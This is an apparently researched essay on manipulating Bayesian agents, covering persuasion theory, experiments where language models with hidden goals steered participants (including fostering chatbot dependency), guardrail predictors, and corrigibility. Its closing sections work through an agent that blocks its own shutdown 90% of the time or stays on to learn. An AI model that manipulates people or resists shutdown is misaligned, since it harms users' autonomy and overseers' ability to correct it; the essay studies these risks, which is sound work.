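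## What does it mean to manipulate a Bayesian agent?

We can't tell from measures of control whether someone has manipulated an agent. The woman who followed the foil to the light switch could still turn the light on or leave it off, so she had 1 bit of empowerment over it, the same as she would have had after her friend's honest tip. To find the difference, we have to look at how each of them influenced her.

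### Five ways to steer an agent

Suppose a man is thinking of buying a used car that rattles and starts badly when cold. The dealer can influence the man's evidence by warming up the engine before he arrives. He can also influence the model the man uses to interpret the evidence. Suppose the man gives a serious fault a probability of 0.3, and thinks that faulty cars rattle with probability 0.8 and sound ones with probability 0.2. Hearing a rattle should raise his probability of a fault to 0.63. If the dealer convinces him that sound cars of this make rattle just as often as faulty ones, his probability of a fault stays at 0.3.

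The dealer can change the man's preferences by getting him to care what his neighbours will think of his car. He can also change precision. If he talks throughout the test drive, the man will give less weight to the sound of the engine. If he hurries the man, the choice will become more random and depend less on what the man wants. The dealer can also change the available actions by moving a cheaper car out of sight.

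Economists usually work with a shorter list. Kamenica (2019) says we can influence what people do by changing their incentives, making an outcome easier to achieve, or giving them information. He studies information, and assumes that people understand how it is generated and update on it correctly. That assumption rules out the dealer's story about rattles and his chatter during the test drive.

None of the five is manipulative in itself. A mechanic who explains which rattles are dangerous also changes the man's model, and a friend who tells him to wait a day before deciding changes the precision of his choice.

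### The prosecutor's test

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows how far someone can steer an agent using evidence alone, without lying, hiding results or exploiting any mistake in reasoning. In its example, a judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and considers both kinds of error equally bad. She therefore convicts if the probability of guilt is above 0.5, and the paper assumes that she also convicts at exactly 0.5. She and the prosecutor both start with a probability of 0.3 that the defendant is guilty.

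The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He decides how to investigate, for example which forensic tests to order, but the law requires him to report the full result. The judge knows how the investigation works and why the prosecutor chose it.

With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone. With a perfect one, she convicts the 30% who are guilty. The prosecutor does best with a test that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent. Out of 100 defendants, it incriminates all 30 of the guilty and 30 of the 70 innocent. The probability that an incriminated defendant is guilty is therefore

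0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.5

This is just enough for the judge to convict. She convicts 60% of defendants, although she knows that 70% are innocent.

Bayes' rule limits how often the prosecutor can get a conviction. If the judge understands the test, her posteriors must average to her prior, as they do here: 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. If the test incriminated any more innocent people, fewer than half of those it incriminated would be guilty, and she would acquit them all. In general, the highest possible conviction rate is the prior divided by the probability of guilt the judge requires. A judge who required 0.9 would convict at most 33% of defendants.

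The prosecutor gains because the judge convicts only if she thinks the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. When the test clears a defendant, that probability falls from 0.3 to zero, but the prosecutor loses nothing because the judge would have acquitted without the test. If she instead set a fine in proportion to the probability of guilt, no test could change the average fine.

By her own standard, the judge gains nothing from the test. If she acquitted everyone, 70% of her verdicts would be correct. With the test, she correctly convicts 30 defendants in 100 and correctly acquits 40, so 70% are still correct. She learns an average of about 0.28 bits per case, but the prosecutor designed the test so that this information would improve his results without improving hers.

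Correct updating therefore doesn't prevent someone from steering an agent. But the prosecutor needs to know a good deal about the judge. Robertson studies a judge who weighs the loss from a wrongful conviction more heavily than the gain from a just verdict. The prosecutor can benefit even if this aversion is extreme, but not if he underestimates it. For example, if he used the test above on a judge who required a 0.9 probability of guilt, she would convict nobody.

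The prosecutor also needs to know the judge's prior. In *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025), he knows only that the court convicts 40% of defendants. If the judge convicts when the probability of guilt is at least 0.5, her prior could be as low as 0.2, in which case half of those she convicts and everyone she acquits are innocent. It could also be almost 0.7, in which case everyone she convicts is guilty and so are nearly half of those she acquits. If the prosecutor designs his test for a prior of 0.3 and the true figure is 0.2, an incriminating result will raise the probability of guilt only to 0.37, and she will acquit everyone.

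The limit on the prosecutor disappears if the judge misunderstands the test. Suppose she thinks it never incriminates an innocent person. He could then use a test that incriminates everybody, and she would convict everybody with complete confidence. Her posteriors would average 1 instead of 0.3. She would still update by Bayes' rule, but with a false model of where her evidence came from. The woman who saw the foil made the same kind of mistake.

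### Where does persuasion become manipulation?

People can manipulate others with the truth as well as with false beliefs. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines deception as deliberately causing false beliefs, and treats it as a special case of manipulation. Suppose a mother doesn't want her son to take a job abroad, and tells him every day how lonely she will be. Many people would call this manipulative even if every word were true. A test that counts persuasion as manipulation only when it relies on false beliefs would miss this case. It would also have to specify which belief must be false. The woman was right that the switch was by the door, and wrong only about what had caused the glint.

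Another possibility is that manipulation has to be hidden. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) lists covertness as one of four aspects of manipulation, along with incentives, intent and harm. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) accepts covertness as a good proxy but notes that guilt trips are an exception. A son may know that his mother is guilt-tripping him into staying at home, and stay anyway. Hidden influence can also be harmless, as when a doctor speaks slowly to calm a patient without explaining why.

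A better version of this test might be whether the influence would still work if the target knew all about it. The honest tip and the prosecutor's test would still work, but the foil would not. However, the guilt trip would probably still work too, so this version would wrongly classify it as non-manipulative.

Intent seems to separate a manipulator from someone who misleads by accident. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* cites a definition on which a system intends a behaviour if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. This condition is weak because every deterministic system is optimal for some imagined goal. Kenton and colleagues' causal test, which checks whether the system would stop the behaviour if it no longer achieved the objective, would be more informative.

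Even a good test of intent would miss some cases. A program that recommends news might learn by trial and error to alarm people, because alarmed people click more. It may not plan anything, and its designers may not know what it has learned, but its users are in the same position as if someone had alarmed them on purpose. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests attributing the intentions of the designers or users to the system, or asking only whether the harm was foreseeable, as in the law of negligence. The second suggestion effectively drops the requirement of intent. Intent isn't sufficient for manipulation either, since the friend with the honest tip also meant to send the woman to the door.

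Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation as deliberately circumventing or weakening someone's capacity to reason. For a Bayesian agent, reasoning means updating on evidence and choosing accordingly. Circumventing it would mean changing the agent's beliefs or choices in some other way, for example by making a buyer too flustered to act on his preferences. This definition explains what is wrong with the guilt trip, if the guilt trip works by wearing the son down. But it also seems to count shouting "Duck!" as manipulation, which it isn't, because the shout deliberately circumvents reasoning when there is no time for it. And it seems to exclude the foil, because the woman's reasoning was faultless. Akbulut and colleagues can include the foil because their definition also covers misrepresenting information to get round informed reasoning, but this brings back the question of which false beliefs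 matter.

Finally, we might say that manipulation makes beliefs less accurate. This time the foil made the woman's belief more accurate, raising the probability she gave to the true location of the switch from 0.5 to 0.8. But if the accomplice would have put the foil by the door wherever the switch was, she would have been confidently wrong in half of such rooms. Her average log score, which measures accuracy by the logarithm of the probability she gave to the truth, would fall from ln 0.5 = −0.693 to

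0.5 ln 0.8 + 0.5 ln 0.2 = −0.916

Manipulation would then be influence that we should expect to make the target's beliefs less accurate, given how the influencer decides what to show. This definition gives the right result for the foil, and it doesn't apply to a friend who is usually right but happens to be wrong about the switch. It fails for the mother, because her son ends up with a more accurate idea of how lonely she will be. It also fails to classify the prosecutor's test as manipulation.

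The foil and the guilt trip may be objectionable for different reasons. The accomplice exploits a false model of the evidence, while the mother uses pressure to influence what her son wants and how clearly he can think about it. The prosecutor does neither. If his test is still objectionable, it is probably because of what he does to innocent defendants rather than to the judge.

### If preferences are priors

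All these proposals assume that we can separate what an agent believes from what it wants. Separating them is harder if preferences are a kind of prior. An agent that learns its preferences from what it sees most often can come to want something just because someone keeps showing that thing to it. A dealer with only blue cars to sell could show such an agent nothing but blue cars until it preferred blue. He would have changed what the agent wanted without showing it anything false.

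Accuracy also becomes a poor guide to whether someone has been manipulated when a theory treats preferences as expectations. A hungry man who expects a full stomach can reduce his surprisal by eating, but someone else could also reduce it by persuading him to expect a full stomach less often. The persuader has corrected an error if the man's preference is literally a forecast, but has taught him to put up with hunger if it is a desire.

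Some versions of active inference store an agent's preferences separately from its predictions, so changing one is different from changing the other. But an observer who saw only the agent's behaviour might not be able to tell which had changed, because different combinations of beliefs and preferences can produce the same actions.

### Experiments with language models

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Each participant gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, then either talked to the language model Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges or read a set of cards. The topics were public policy, a choice between two fictitious investment funds, and a choice between two fictitious health supplements.

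The researchers always gave the model a hidden goal of moving the participant towards one side. In one condition, they told it to use manipulative tactics. In another, they gave it the goal without that instruction and told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation. The cards were also slanted towards one side. Afterwards, participants gave their opinion again and could act on it, for example by investing part of their bonus.

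Some participants initially disagreed with the side that the model or the cards favoured. On the investment question, 35% of those who read the cards changed sides, compared with 65% of those who talked to the model when it used manipulative tactics. The odds of changing sides were 0.54 and 1.87, which gives an odds ratio of 3.44. The table gives these ratios for all three topics. A ratio of 1 would mean the model did no better than the cards.

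| Topic | Odds ratio, model told to use manipulative tactics | Odds ratio, model told not to deceive |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | 3.44 | 3.05 |
| Public policy | 2.10 | 1.83 |
| Health | 1.42 | 0.79 (not significant) |

The effect on behaviour was smaller. Of those who read the investment cards, 52% invested some of their bonus, compared with 62% of those who talked to the manipulative model and 60% of those who talked to the other model. On the other two topics, the model made no significant difference to whether people gave up money.

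The researchers used another language model to look for eight manipulative tactics in the policy conversations, such as appeals to guilt or fear and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of responses when the researchers had asked for such tactics, and in 8.8% when they hadn't. But opinions on policy didn't change significantly more when the researchers had asked for them. Appeals to fear and guilt were even associated with less change of opinion, perhaps because they put people off, or because the model used them when someone was already resisting. The counts are uncertain, since the judging model agreed with human raters only 57% of the time on a set of difficult examples.

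These experiments don't show how much of the effect manipulation caused. To measure that, the researchers would have had to compare the manipulative model with a chatbot that argued openly for the same side. Talking to any chatbot may change minds more than reading cards does. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that conversation may have helped people engage with the details of the investments. They call what they measured "persuasive efficacy" because both persuasive and manipulative tactics may have contributed to the changes. The results also varied by country, and Indian participants usually differed from British and American ones.

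In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,035 people in the US and the UK, who asked GPT-4o for everyday advice on subjects such as money, work and loneliness. The model had a harmful hidden goal, a beneficial one or none, and in each case it either did or didn't receive a profile of the person. For example, when someone said they were lonely, the harmful goal was to make them more dependent on the chatbot. Before and after a conversation of five to ten exchanges, participants rated a related statement, such as "AI can provide emotional or mental health support", from 0 to 100.

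The ratings moved by about 16 points on average, counting changes in either direction. Shen and colleagues then applied nine measures from earlier research, most designed to detect deception, manipulation or unethical persuasion in a text. Eight had no significant correlation with the size of the change. The ninth, an overall rating of how persuasive the conversation was, correlated at only 0.137.

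Counting changes in either direction may have weakened the correlations. A person who reacted against the chatbot counts the same as one it persuaded, and some people would probably have given a slightly different number the second time anyway. The study also measured beliefs only right after the conversation. But the result makes sense for Bayesian agents, because the effect of a message depends on the listener's prior and on how much they trust the source, neither of which is in the text.

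Language models did better when Shen and colleagues asked them to predict each person's new rating. Their predictions correlated with the size and direction of the change at between 0.38 and 0.46. The best model's typical error was still about 20 points, compared with about 22 for guessing the average change for everyone.

AI systems can also influence one another. *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that deception was generally more effective than persuasion or coercion.

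### Preserving a person's agency

Some of the chatbots in the studies above had hidden goals besides doing what the person wanted. Mitelut and colleagues argue that even an "intent-aligned" system, one that tries to do what people want, can reduce human agency. A person's intentions depend partly on their surroundings, and an AI system could become an important part of those surroundings. Changing people's intentions may be easier for the system than satisfying the original ones. It could do this without lying, seeking power or trying to reduce anyone's agency. The person might not notice, because people can feel in control when they aren't.

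They also argue that human approval is a poor safeguard. A system that learns from people's judgements learns to propose what people will accept, and people may accept a proposal because they can't foresee how it will affect their future options.

Mitelut and colleagues therefore want AI systems to assess the effect of each action on human agency separately from its other benefits. They define a person's agency as the total value of the goals available to her:

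F(t) = Σ f(g, t)

The sum is over goals g that would promote her well-being, and f measures how much a goal would contribute to her long-term well-being and how able she is to achieve it. Unlike empowerment, this definition gives little weight to trivial options, such as a prisoner's choice of radio stations.

Simply maximising F would allow a large gain in one goal to make up for losing another. Mitelut and colleagues therefore score an action a by

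K(a) = Σ U(g) f(g, t + 1)

Here U(g) is 1 if the action leaves the goal at least as valuable as before, and otherwise ζ, the penalty for a loss. When an action affects several people, the sum covers all their goals. The AI system should choose the action that maximizes K(a) plus the rating it expects the person to give the action in light of her intentions.

This formula doesn't work as intended. Suppose a woman could become a nurse, move abroad or learn the piano, with values of 5, 3 and 2, for a total of 10. An AI system's advice would raise the value of nursing to 9 and make moving abroad impossible. The score then rises to 9 + ζ × 0 + 2 = 11, whatever the value of ζ. Because ζ multiplies the goal's remaining value, the penalty is zero when nothing remains. A large negative ζ makes this worse, because destroying a goal completely then scores higher than damaging it slightly.

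One could repair the formula by penalising the value lost instead. Subtracting an extra 2 units for each unit lost would give the advice a score of 11 − 2 × 3 = 5, well below the original 10.

### How a small nudge adds up

Mitelut and colleagues illustrate their argument with simulations of a person choosing repeatedly among four actions. In the first simulation, one action pays 1 every time, another pays 4 a quarter of the time, a third pays 10 a tenth of the time, and the last pays 100 once in a hundred times. Each pays 1 on average, and the person chooses among them at random. An AI system watches 10,000 choices and estimates the value of each action by temporal-difference learning, moving its estimate a tenth of the way towards each new reward.

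Over ten runs, the system favoured the first action 23% of the time, the second 28%, the third 31% and the fourth 18%, although the person had no reason to prefer any of them. This bias comes from how the system learns. When the fourth action produces a reward, its estimated value jumps from near zero to about 10. The estimate then takes about 22 unrewarded attempts to fall below 1, after which the system underestimates the action until the next reward. So far the bias does no harm, because all four actions are equally good and the system doesn't influence the person.

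In the second simulation, the value the person places on each action drifts at random, and the AI system still has no influence. After 10,000 steps, the person still chooses all four actions about equally often. The third simulation adds a system that recommends the action it estimates the person values most, and each recommendation slightly raises that action's value to her. This nudge is only 1/200 the size of the random influences, yet the person gradually comes to choose a single action almost all the time.

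Nudges in the same direction accumulate, while random influences largely cancel out. For example, 10,000 random steps of size 1 typically leave a net change of about 100, while 10,000 nudges of 0.005 add up to 50. The nudges also reinforce whichever action is ahead. When the system knew only the person's original values and couldn't update them, she still lost her other options, but more slowly. Those options survived better when the researchers set a firm limit on how far the system could change any action's value, a result they call trivial.

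The third simulation shows that a small bias can have a large effect, but it assumes that recommendations make people value things more. Real people sometimes get bored or resent advice. The other three actions also remain available, so the person's empowerment needn't have changed, but she now values those actions differently. She even earns more reward, by the standard of her new values, than she would have without the system. Whether this is a loss of agency depends on whether f in the formal definition measures her goals by her old values, her new ones or something else.

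### Who decides which goals to protect?

One objection Mitelut and colleagues answer is that no system could carry out the calculation, since it would have to predict the effects of each action on every goal of everyone it might affect, far into the future. They accept that a perfect solution may be intractable and suggest instead checking actions against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which protects, for example, liberty and freedom of opinion. This would catch serious harms but would probably miss the case of the person with four options, whose rights nobody has violated.

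They also concede that these checks would slow AI development, and say only that the alternative is probably the loss of human agency. Another objection is that people normally give up some control in exchange for security, as they do by living under laws. They ask in reply who would have the right to make that exchange for everyone, and whether it could ever be safe to hand nearly all control to an AI system.

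Agency foundations is a proposed field of research on such problems. It would study, for example, how a very powerful AI system could play games with weaker agents without harming their long-term prospects. The system might not need to know what the other agents wanted if it could increase the number of good options open to them. The field would also study how neural networks represent other agents, how to express human rights mathematically, and how to learn what people value from their brain activity as well as their behaviour.

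A more difficult objection is that the formal definition is paternalistic. In it, f measures a goal by how much it contributes to a person's long-term well-being, and the person may disagree with that measure. Mitelut and colleagues say that people can't always judge this contribution correctly, and that AI systems must increasingly judge it for them. They even think it feasible that safe systems that chose people's goals would promote well-being better than systems that pursued the goals people chose for themselves.

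A system that protected people's options could easily get in the way of reasonable choices. Someone who marries, takes a religious vow or throws away his cigarettes closes off options on purpose. If the woman had decided after careful thought to give up moving abroad to become a nurse, a system with a strong penalty for lost goals would advise against it. Shen and colleagues similarly note, when discussing their chatbots' beneficial goals, that steering someone away from a considered choice may be good for society but still paternalistic towards that person.

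The system could avoid paternalism by asking the woman which goals she wants to keep. But if it had been advising her for years, it might have partly shaped her answer, which is the problem the definition was supposed to solve. It could instead rely on what she wanted before she started using it, but then it would hold her to her old preferences even if she had changed her mind for good reasons. To separate those reasons from the system's influence, we would need to distinguish persuasion from manipulation, which none of the definitions above lets us do.

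## What do these theories say about AI systems?

An AI system can change what people want even if it has no goals of its own, so whether it has beliefs and goals is a separate question. That question is hard to answer for language models because developers first train them only to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text, which seems more like perception than action.

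### Language models as active inference agents

Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023), in *Predictive Minds*, argue that language models are unusual active inference agents. In their account, the training text is the model's sensory input, and training reduces prediction error as perception does in a brain. The model's outputs are its actions, because people publish them, carry out the plans in them and feed them into other software. In 2023, models lacked a fast link from action back to perception. A person who moves her hand sees it move at once, but a model's outputs could affect its successor's training only if they were included in the next training text, perhaps a year later.

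Kulveit and his co-authors use this gap to explain some odd behaviour in language models. A model learns as if it were overhearing conversations that keep switching between speakers, years and fictional worlds, so it sometimes continues a factual question as if it were a story. It also has trouble locating itself. Someone who could see a building only through dozens of security cameras might struggle to work out which figure was her, but she could find out quickly by waving. A model that never sees the effects of its actions can't run a similar test.

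Filan objects that each token a model produces immediately becomes part of its input, so the loop from output to input already seems closed. Kulveit replies that it is closed only while the model runs, and that the model learned mostly from text it had no part in producing.

Both halves of the loop have since become tighter. When a language model runs a program and reads the error message, it gets the result of its action within seconds. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes training language models to predict how such environments will respond to an agent, a skill its authors think researchers have neglected in favour of choosing actions. Training has changed too. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, point out that developers now follow the initial training with methods that reward outputs for their effects on the people judging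 them. (Kulveit and his co-authors had counted this as a minimal loop, since it doesn't use what happens after the model's release.)

*Predictive Minds* predicts that closing the loop between a model's outputs and its later inputs will make the model more agentic, even if nobody intends it, because changing the world is one way to reduce prediction error. Today's agents are a poor test of this because developers also reward them for completing tasks, which could itself make them more agentic. A better test would close the loop but train the model only on prediction.

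A model that has had only its initial training also has nothing like a person's fixed prior for body temperature. Kulveit suggests that later training provides a substitute by fixing the model's beliefs about what a helpful assistant would say. Filan doubted in 2024 that such beliefs were very firmly fixed, because someone could undo the safety training of a very large model for under $100.

Kenton and colleagues' causal test may be easier to apply to a language model than to an ant colony, because an experimenter can tell the model what has changed. She could ask it to save a file, then explain that the "save" and "delete" commands have swapped functions. If the model switches commands, its choice depends on the consequences, at least for a goal she gave it.

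### What a capable agent must know

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent can reach many different goals, we can work out the probabilities of its actions' effects from its behaviour. We can therefore infer something about what the agent has learned without looking inside it.

Suppose a door opens on 70% of pushes. We tell a robot to push it ten times and give it two ways to succeed. If it beeps first, the door must open at most k times. If it flashes a light first, the door must open more than k times. When k is 6, beeping succeeds with probability 0.35, so a perfect agent flashes its light. When k is 7, beeping succeeds with probability 0.62, so it beeps. We can find the value of k at which the robot switches from flashing to beeping, and infer from it that the door opens on roughly 70% of pushes.

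Real agents make mistakes, so the theorem requires only that the agent achieve each goal with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability. If p is the true probability of a transition and n is the largest number of sub-goals in a goal, the error in our estimate is at most

√[2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

With δ = 0.1 and n = 100, the error for the door is at most 0.07. For an accident with a probability of 0.001, the error is at most 0.005, five times the probability itself. A competent agent may therefore know very little about rare disasters, which matters if we want to use its model to check whether its plans are safe.

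The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that the transition probabilities never change. It also assumes that the agent sees the full state and doesn't choose at random. Many real environments break these assumptions. For example, an agent that deletes a file with no backup can't return to the earlier state. The theorem also doesn't cover agents that aim only at the next state. However, the proof doesn't need every possible goal. In a test with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues recovered a fairly accurate model from agents that failed completely at some goals.

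*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops two of the assumptions, so the agent may choose actions at random and may see only part of the state. But the goals still concern the true state, so an agent can achieve one without knowing that it has. If the goals concerned only what the agent observes, it might not need to know the underlying world at all. Cifuentes also notes that there is no penalty for delay. After the first action, moving at random is optimal for the goals in the proof, and a time limit might make the result false.

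The theorem also doesn't show that an agent uses its model to plan. A lookup table with an answer for every goal and history would meet the theorem's conditions, just as the copied office robot did. Because the agent must be competent in the real world, we can learn little from the theorem about agents with false beliefs, such as the woman who followed the foil. For those cases, Richens and colleagues suggest a variant that assumes the agent acts nearly optimally by its own model and recovers that model instead.

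### A system that only forms beliefs

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes building a system that models the world but has no goals. This "Scientist AI" would generate theories to explain data and use them to estimate the probability that an answer is true. Scientists could use it to suggest hypotheses, and developers could use it as a guardrail that blocks an AI agent's action if the probability of harm is too high. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch, and suggests supplementing the system's assessments with other, partly independent controls.

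The 2026 version of the proposal separates what people say from what is true. If a company states that its product is safe, the system records only that the company said so, and treats the product's safety as a hidden state. Suppose the system's prior for safety is 0.5, and companies make this statement about 95% of safe products and 80% of unsafe ones. The statement raises the probability of safety only to 0.54. A system that imitated its training text might instead repeat the company's claim.

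The proposal also requires that training never reward a predictor for the effects of its predictions. Suppose half the people in a town call a drink "soda" and half call it "pop". Predictor A gives each word a probability of 0.5. Predictor B gives "soda" 0.9, and if developers release it, people copy it until nine in ten say "soda". On text from before the release, A has an average surprisal of 0.69 nats and B has 1.20, so A is better. On text from after each predictor's own release, A still has 0.69, but B has only 0.33. Developers who compared accuracy after release would pick B, which did better by changing which word people use. Bengio and colleagues therefore forbid choosing predictors this way.

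### Does prediction stay free of agency?

Kulveit thinks pure prediction is unstable, because a system with any feedback loop will gradually pull the world towards its predictions. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and his co-authors reply that training on a fixed set of data doesn't encourage this. The example of the two words suggests that both could be right about different loops, because selecting predictors by their later accuracy favours those that influence what they predict, while training on old text doesn't.

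A loop can still cause problems without that selection. The proposal allows developers to add the effects of a released predictor to the data for a later one. If the first predictor slightly overestimates the use of "soda" and people copy it, the next predictor's data will contain more "soda", and so on. The town drifts towards one word even though no predictor is optimizing for that.

Training might also produce a goal-directed predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues argue that this is unlikely, because causing a serious harm would usually take many coordinated errors, such as repeatedly telling the guardrail that dangerous actions are safe. They prove that the probability of getting a dangerous predictor is at most C × R. Here R is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors among those with about the same training error, before training favours any of them, and C is the largest factor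 by which training can multiply that fraction. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the probability would be at most one in 10,000. The 2026 paper argues that both numbers are small, but nobody has measured either for a real system. The paper also gives only a list of requirements for the step that separates claims from facts, not a finished design.

Some predictions make themselves true. If depositors trust the system, a forecast that a bank will collapse may cause a run on it, while a forecast that it will survive may save it. Either forecast would be accurate, so accuracy can't determine which to publish. The 2026 design leaves this choice to separate code with explicit rules that people can check. The 2025 proposal is instead to predict what would happen if the system didn't exist or had no influence, but this could give the wrong answer about a bank whose depositors do read the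 forecast.

A predictor with no goals can still be part of an agent. We could ask it, "Given that this project succeeded, what did its manager do first?", carry out the answer, and then ask what the manager did next. This is control as inference, where the question supplies the goal. Even if the predictor is honest, the combined system could pursue a harmful goal, or take foolish risks because assuming success can mean assuming good luck. Bengio and his co-authors set aside deliberate misuse and the safety of agents built on the predictor.

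Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, would allow AI systems some agency but control how much. They propose measuring how rigidly a system keeps its preferences, how independently it works and how persistently it pursues a goal, then adjusting each by changing the model's internal activity. They haven't tested this method. It could be useful if the three properties are separate from intelligence, but making an agent less persistent might also make it worse at its job.

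### Would active inference agents be easier to inspect?

Some researchers think active inference could make agents safer because it represents beliefs and preferences explicitly. This is true of small agents. Anyone can read the T-maze agent's log preference of 2 for cheese, change it to −2, and expect the agent to avoid cheese. But Wen, who advocates the approach, concedes in *A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference* (2025) that in complex environments these tables of numbers are no easier to read than the weights of a neural network.

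Wen's solution is to have a language model write the beliefs and preferences in ordinary sentences. The proposed system would work as follows:

1. Each agent writes down what it expects to observe in each state, how actions change states, what it prefers and what it believes at the start.
2. After each observation, it assesses in words how well its beliefs fit, using two equivalent formulas for variational free energy. It repeats this until the two assessments agree.
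3. It proposes several plans and ranks them by expected free energy, again using two formulas.
4. It carries out the best plan itself, passes it to an agent it has worked with before, or recruits a new one.
5. Agents report errors to those above them and receive preferences in return, with human values at the top.
6. An agent that can no longer choose decisively creates specialised offspring. If errors persist, the system creates agents with different beliefs and preferences.

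Wen hasn't tested any of this, but proposes experiments on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of visual puzzles. These would measure, among other things, how agents respond to human feedback during a task.

The check in the second step compares two formulas for variational free energy that are equal by algebra, so a disagreement would reveal a slip in the language model's reasoning. But the formulas agree whether the agent's beliefs are true or false, so passing the check wouldn't show that the agent had understood its situation.

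The sentences also may not control what the agent does. Wen criticises another approach because a model may learn to produce "safe-sounding" responses unconnected with its behaviour, and the same could happen here. An experimenter could test for this by editing a stated preference and checking whether the agent's choices change to match.

Wen also claims that mistakes by lower agents can't spread past their Markov blankets without approval from above. But a Markov blanket doesn't check whether a message is true. If a lower agent sends a false report through the proper channel, the agent above may believe it and therefore approve a bad plan.

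### A game-playing agent with readable parts

*AXIOM* (2025) presents an active inference agent that its developers built and tested. It learns to play simple video games using four linked models. The first groups pixels into objects, the second sorts objects into types, the third learns kinds of movement such as falling or bouncing, and the fourth learns how objects affect one another. The agent adds new categories when the existing ones can't explain what it sees, and later merges those it doesn't need.

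The researchers compared AXIOM with popular deep reinforcement learning methods on ten games, with 10,000 steps of play in each. They report that AXIOM could outperform these methods in both final performance and learning speed. Several of the researchers work for Verses, a company that sells the approach, and the team designed the games as well as the agent. The games have single-coloured objects that follow smooth paths and interact only occasionally, which suits an agent that starts with assumptions about objects. The other methods lack those assumptions, so we can't tell from this comparison alone how much active inference contributed. The researchers also say they haven't tried AXIOM on the complicated control tasks common in reinforcement learning.

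AXIOM's variables are readable partly because its games are simple. A person can check a model of one ball and one paddle, but ten objects form 45 pairs and 1,000 objects form 499,500, too many for anyone to check even if every variable had a clear meaning. AXIOM considers fewer pairs by using only the nearest object when it predicts an interaction, but in a more complicated world a more distant object might matter more.

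### Would such an agent accept correction?

AI safety researchers call an agent corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. Wen argues that active inference encourages corrigibility because agents try to avoid surprise and so respond to feedback. But an agent can avoid surprise by preventing the feedback. Kulveit notes that an active inference system with no further preferences would tend to make its environment more predictable, and an engineer who might change its settings at any time is hard to predict.

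An agent that prefers to keep running has a reason to resist being switched off. Suppose its preferences give running a probability of 0.9 and being off a probability of 0.1. If an engineer is about to switch it off, the expected free energy is −ln 0.1 = 2.30 for allowing the shutdown and −ln 0.9 = 0.11 for blocking it. Under the softmax rule, the agent blocks the shutdown 90% of the time. Wen expects some self-preservation to emerge in the proposed system and recommends watching for "survival strategies" among obsolete agents.

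Even an agent with no preference for staying on may stay on in order to learn. Suppose it has no preference between being off and either answer to a yes-or-no question, and could settle the question by staying on. If it thinks the answers equally likely, staying on brings 0.693 nats of information, so it stays on with probability 2/3. A preference of 1 nat for obeying the engineer's instruction to switch off would outweigh this, but not the 6.93 nats from ten such questions. The designer would therefore have to know how much the agent could still learn before deciding how strongly it should prefer to obey.

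Curiosity can also help. An agent that is unsure whether its work is useful has a reason to ask the engineer, because her opinion is informative. But once she has answered, the agent still needs a reason to do what she wants.
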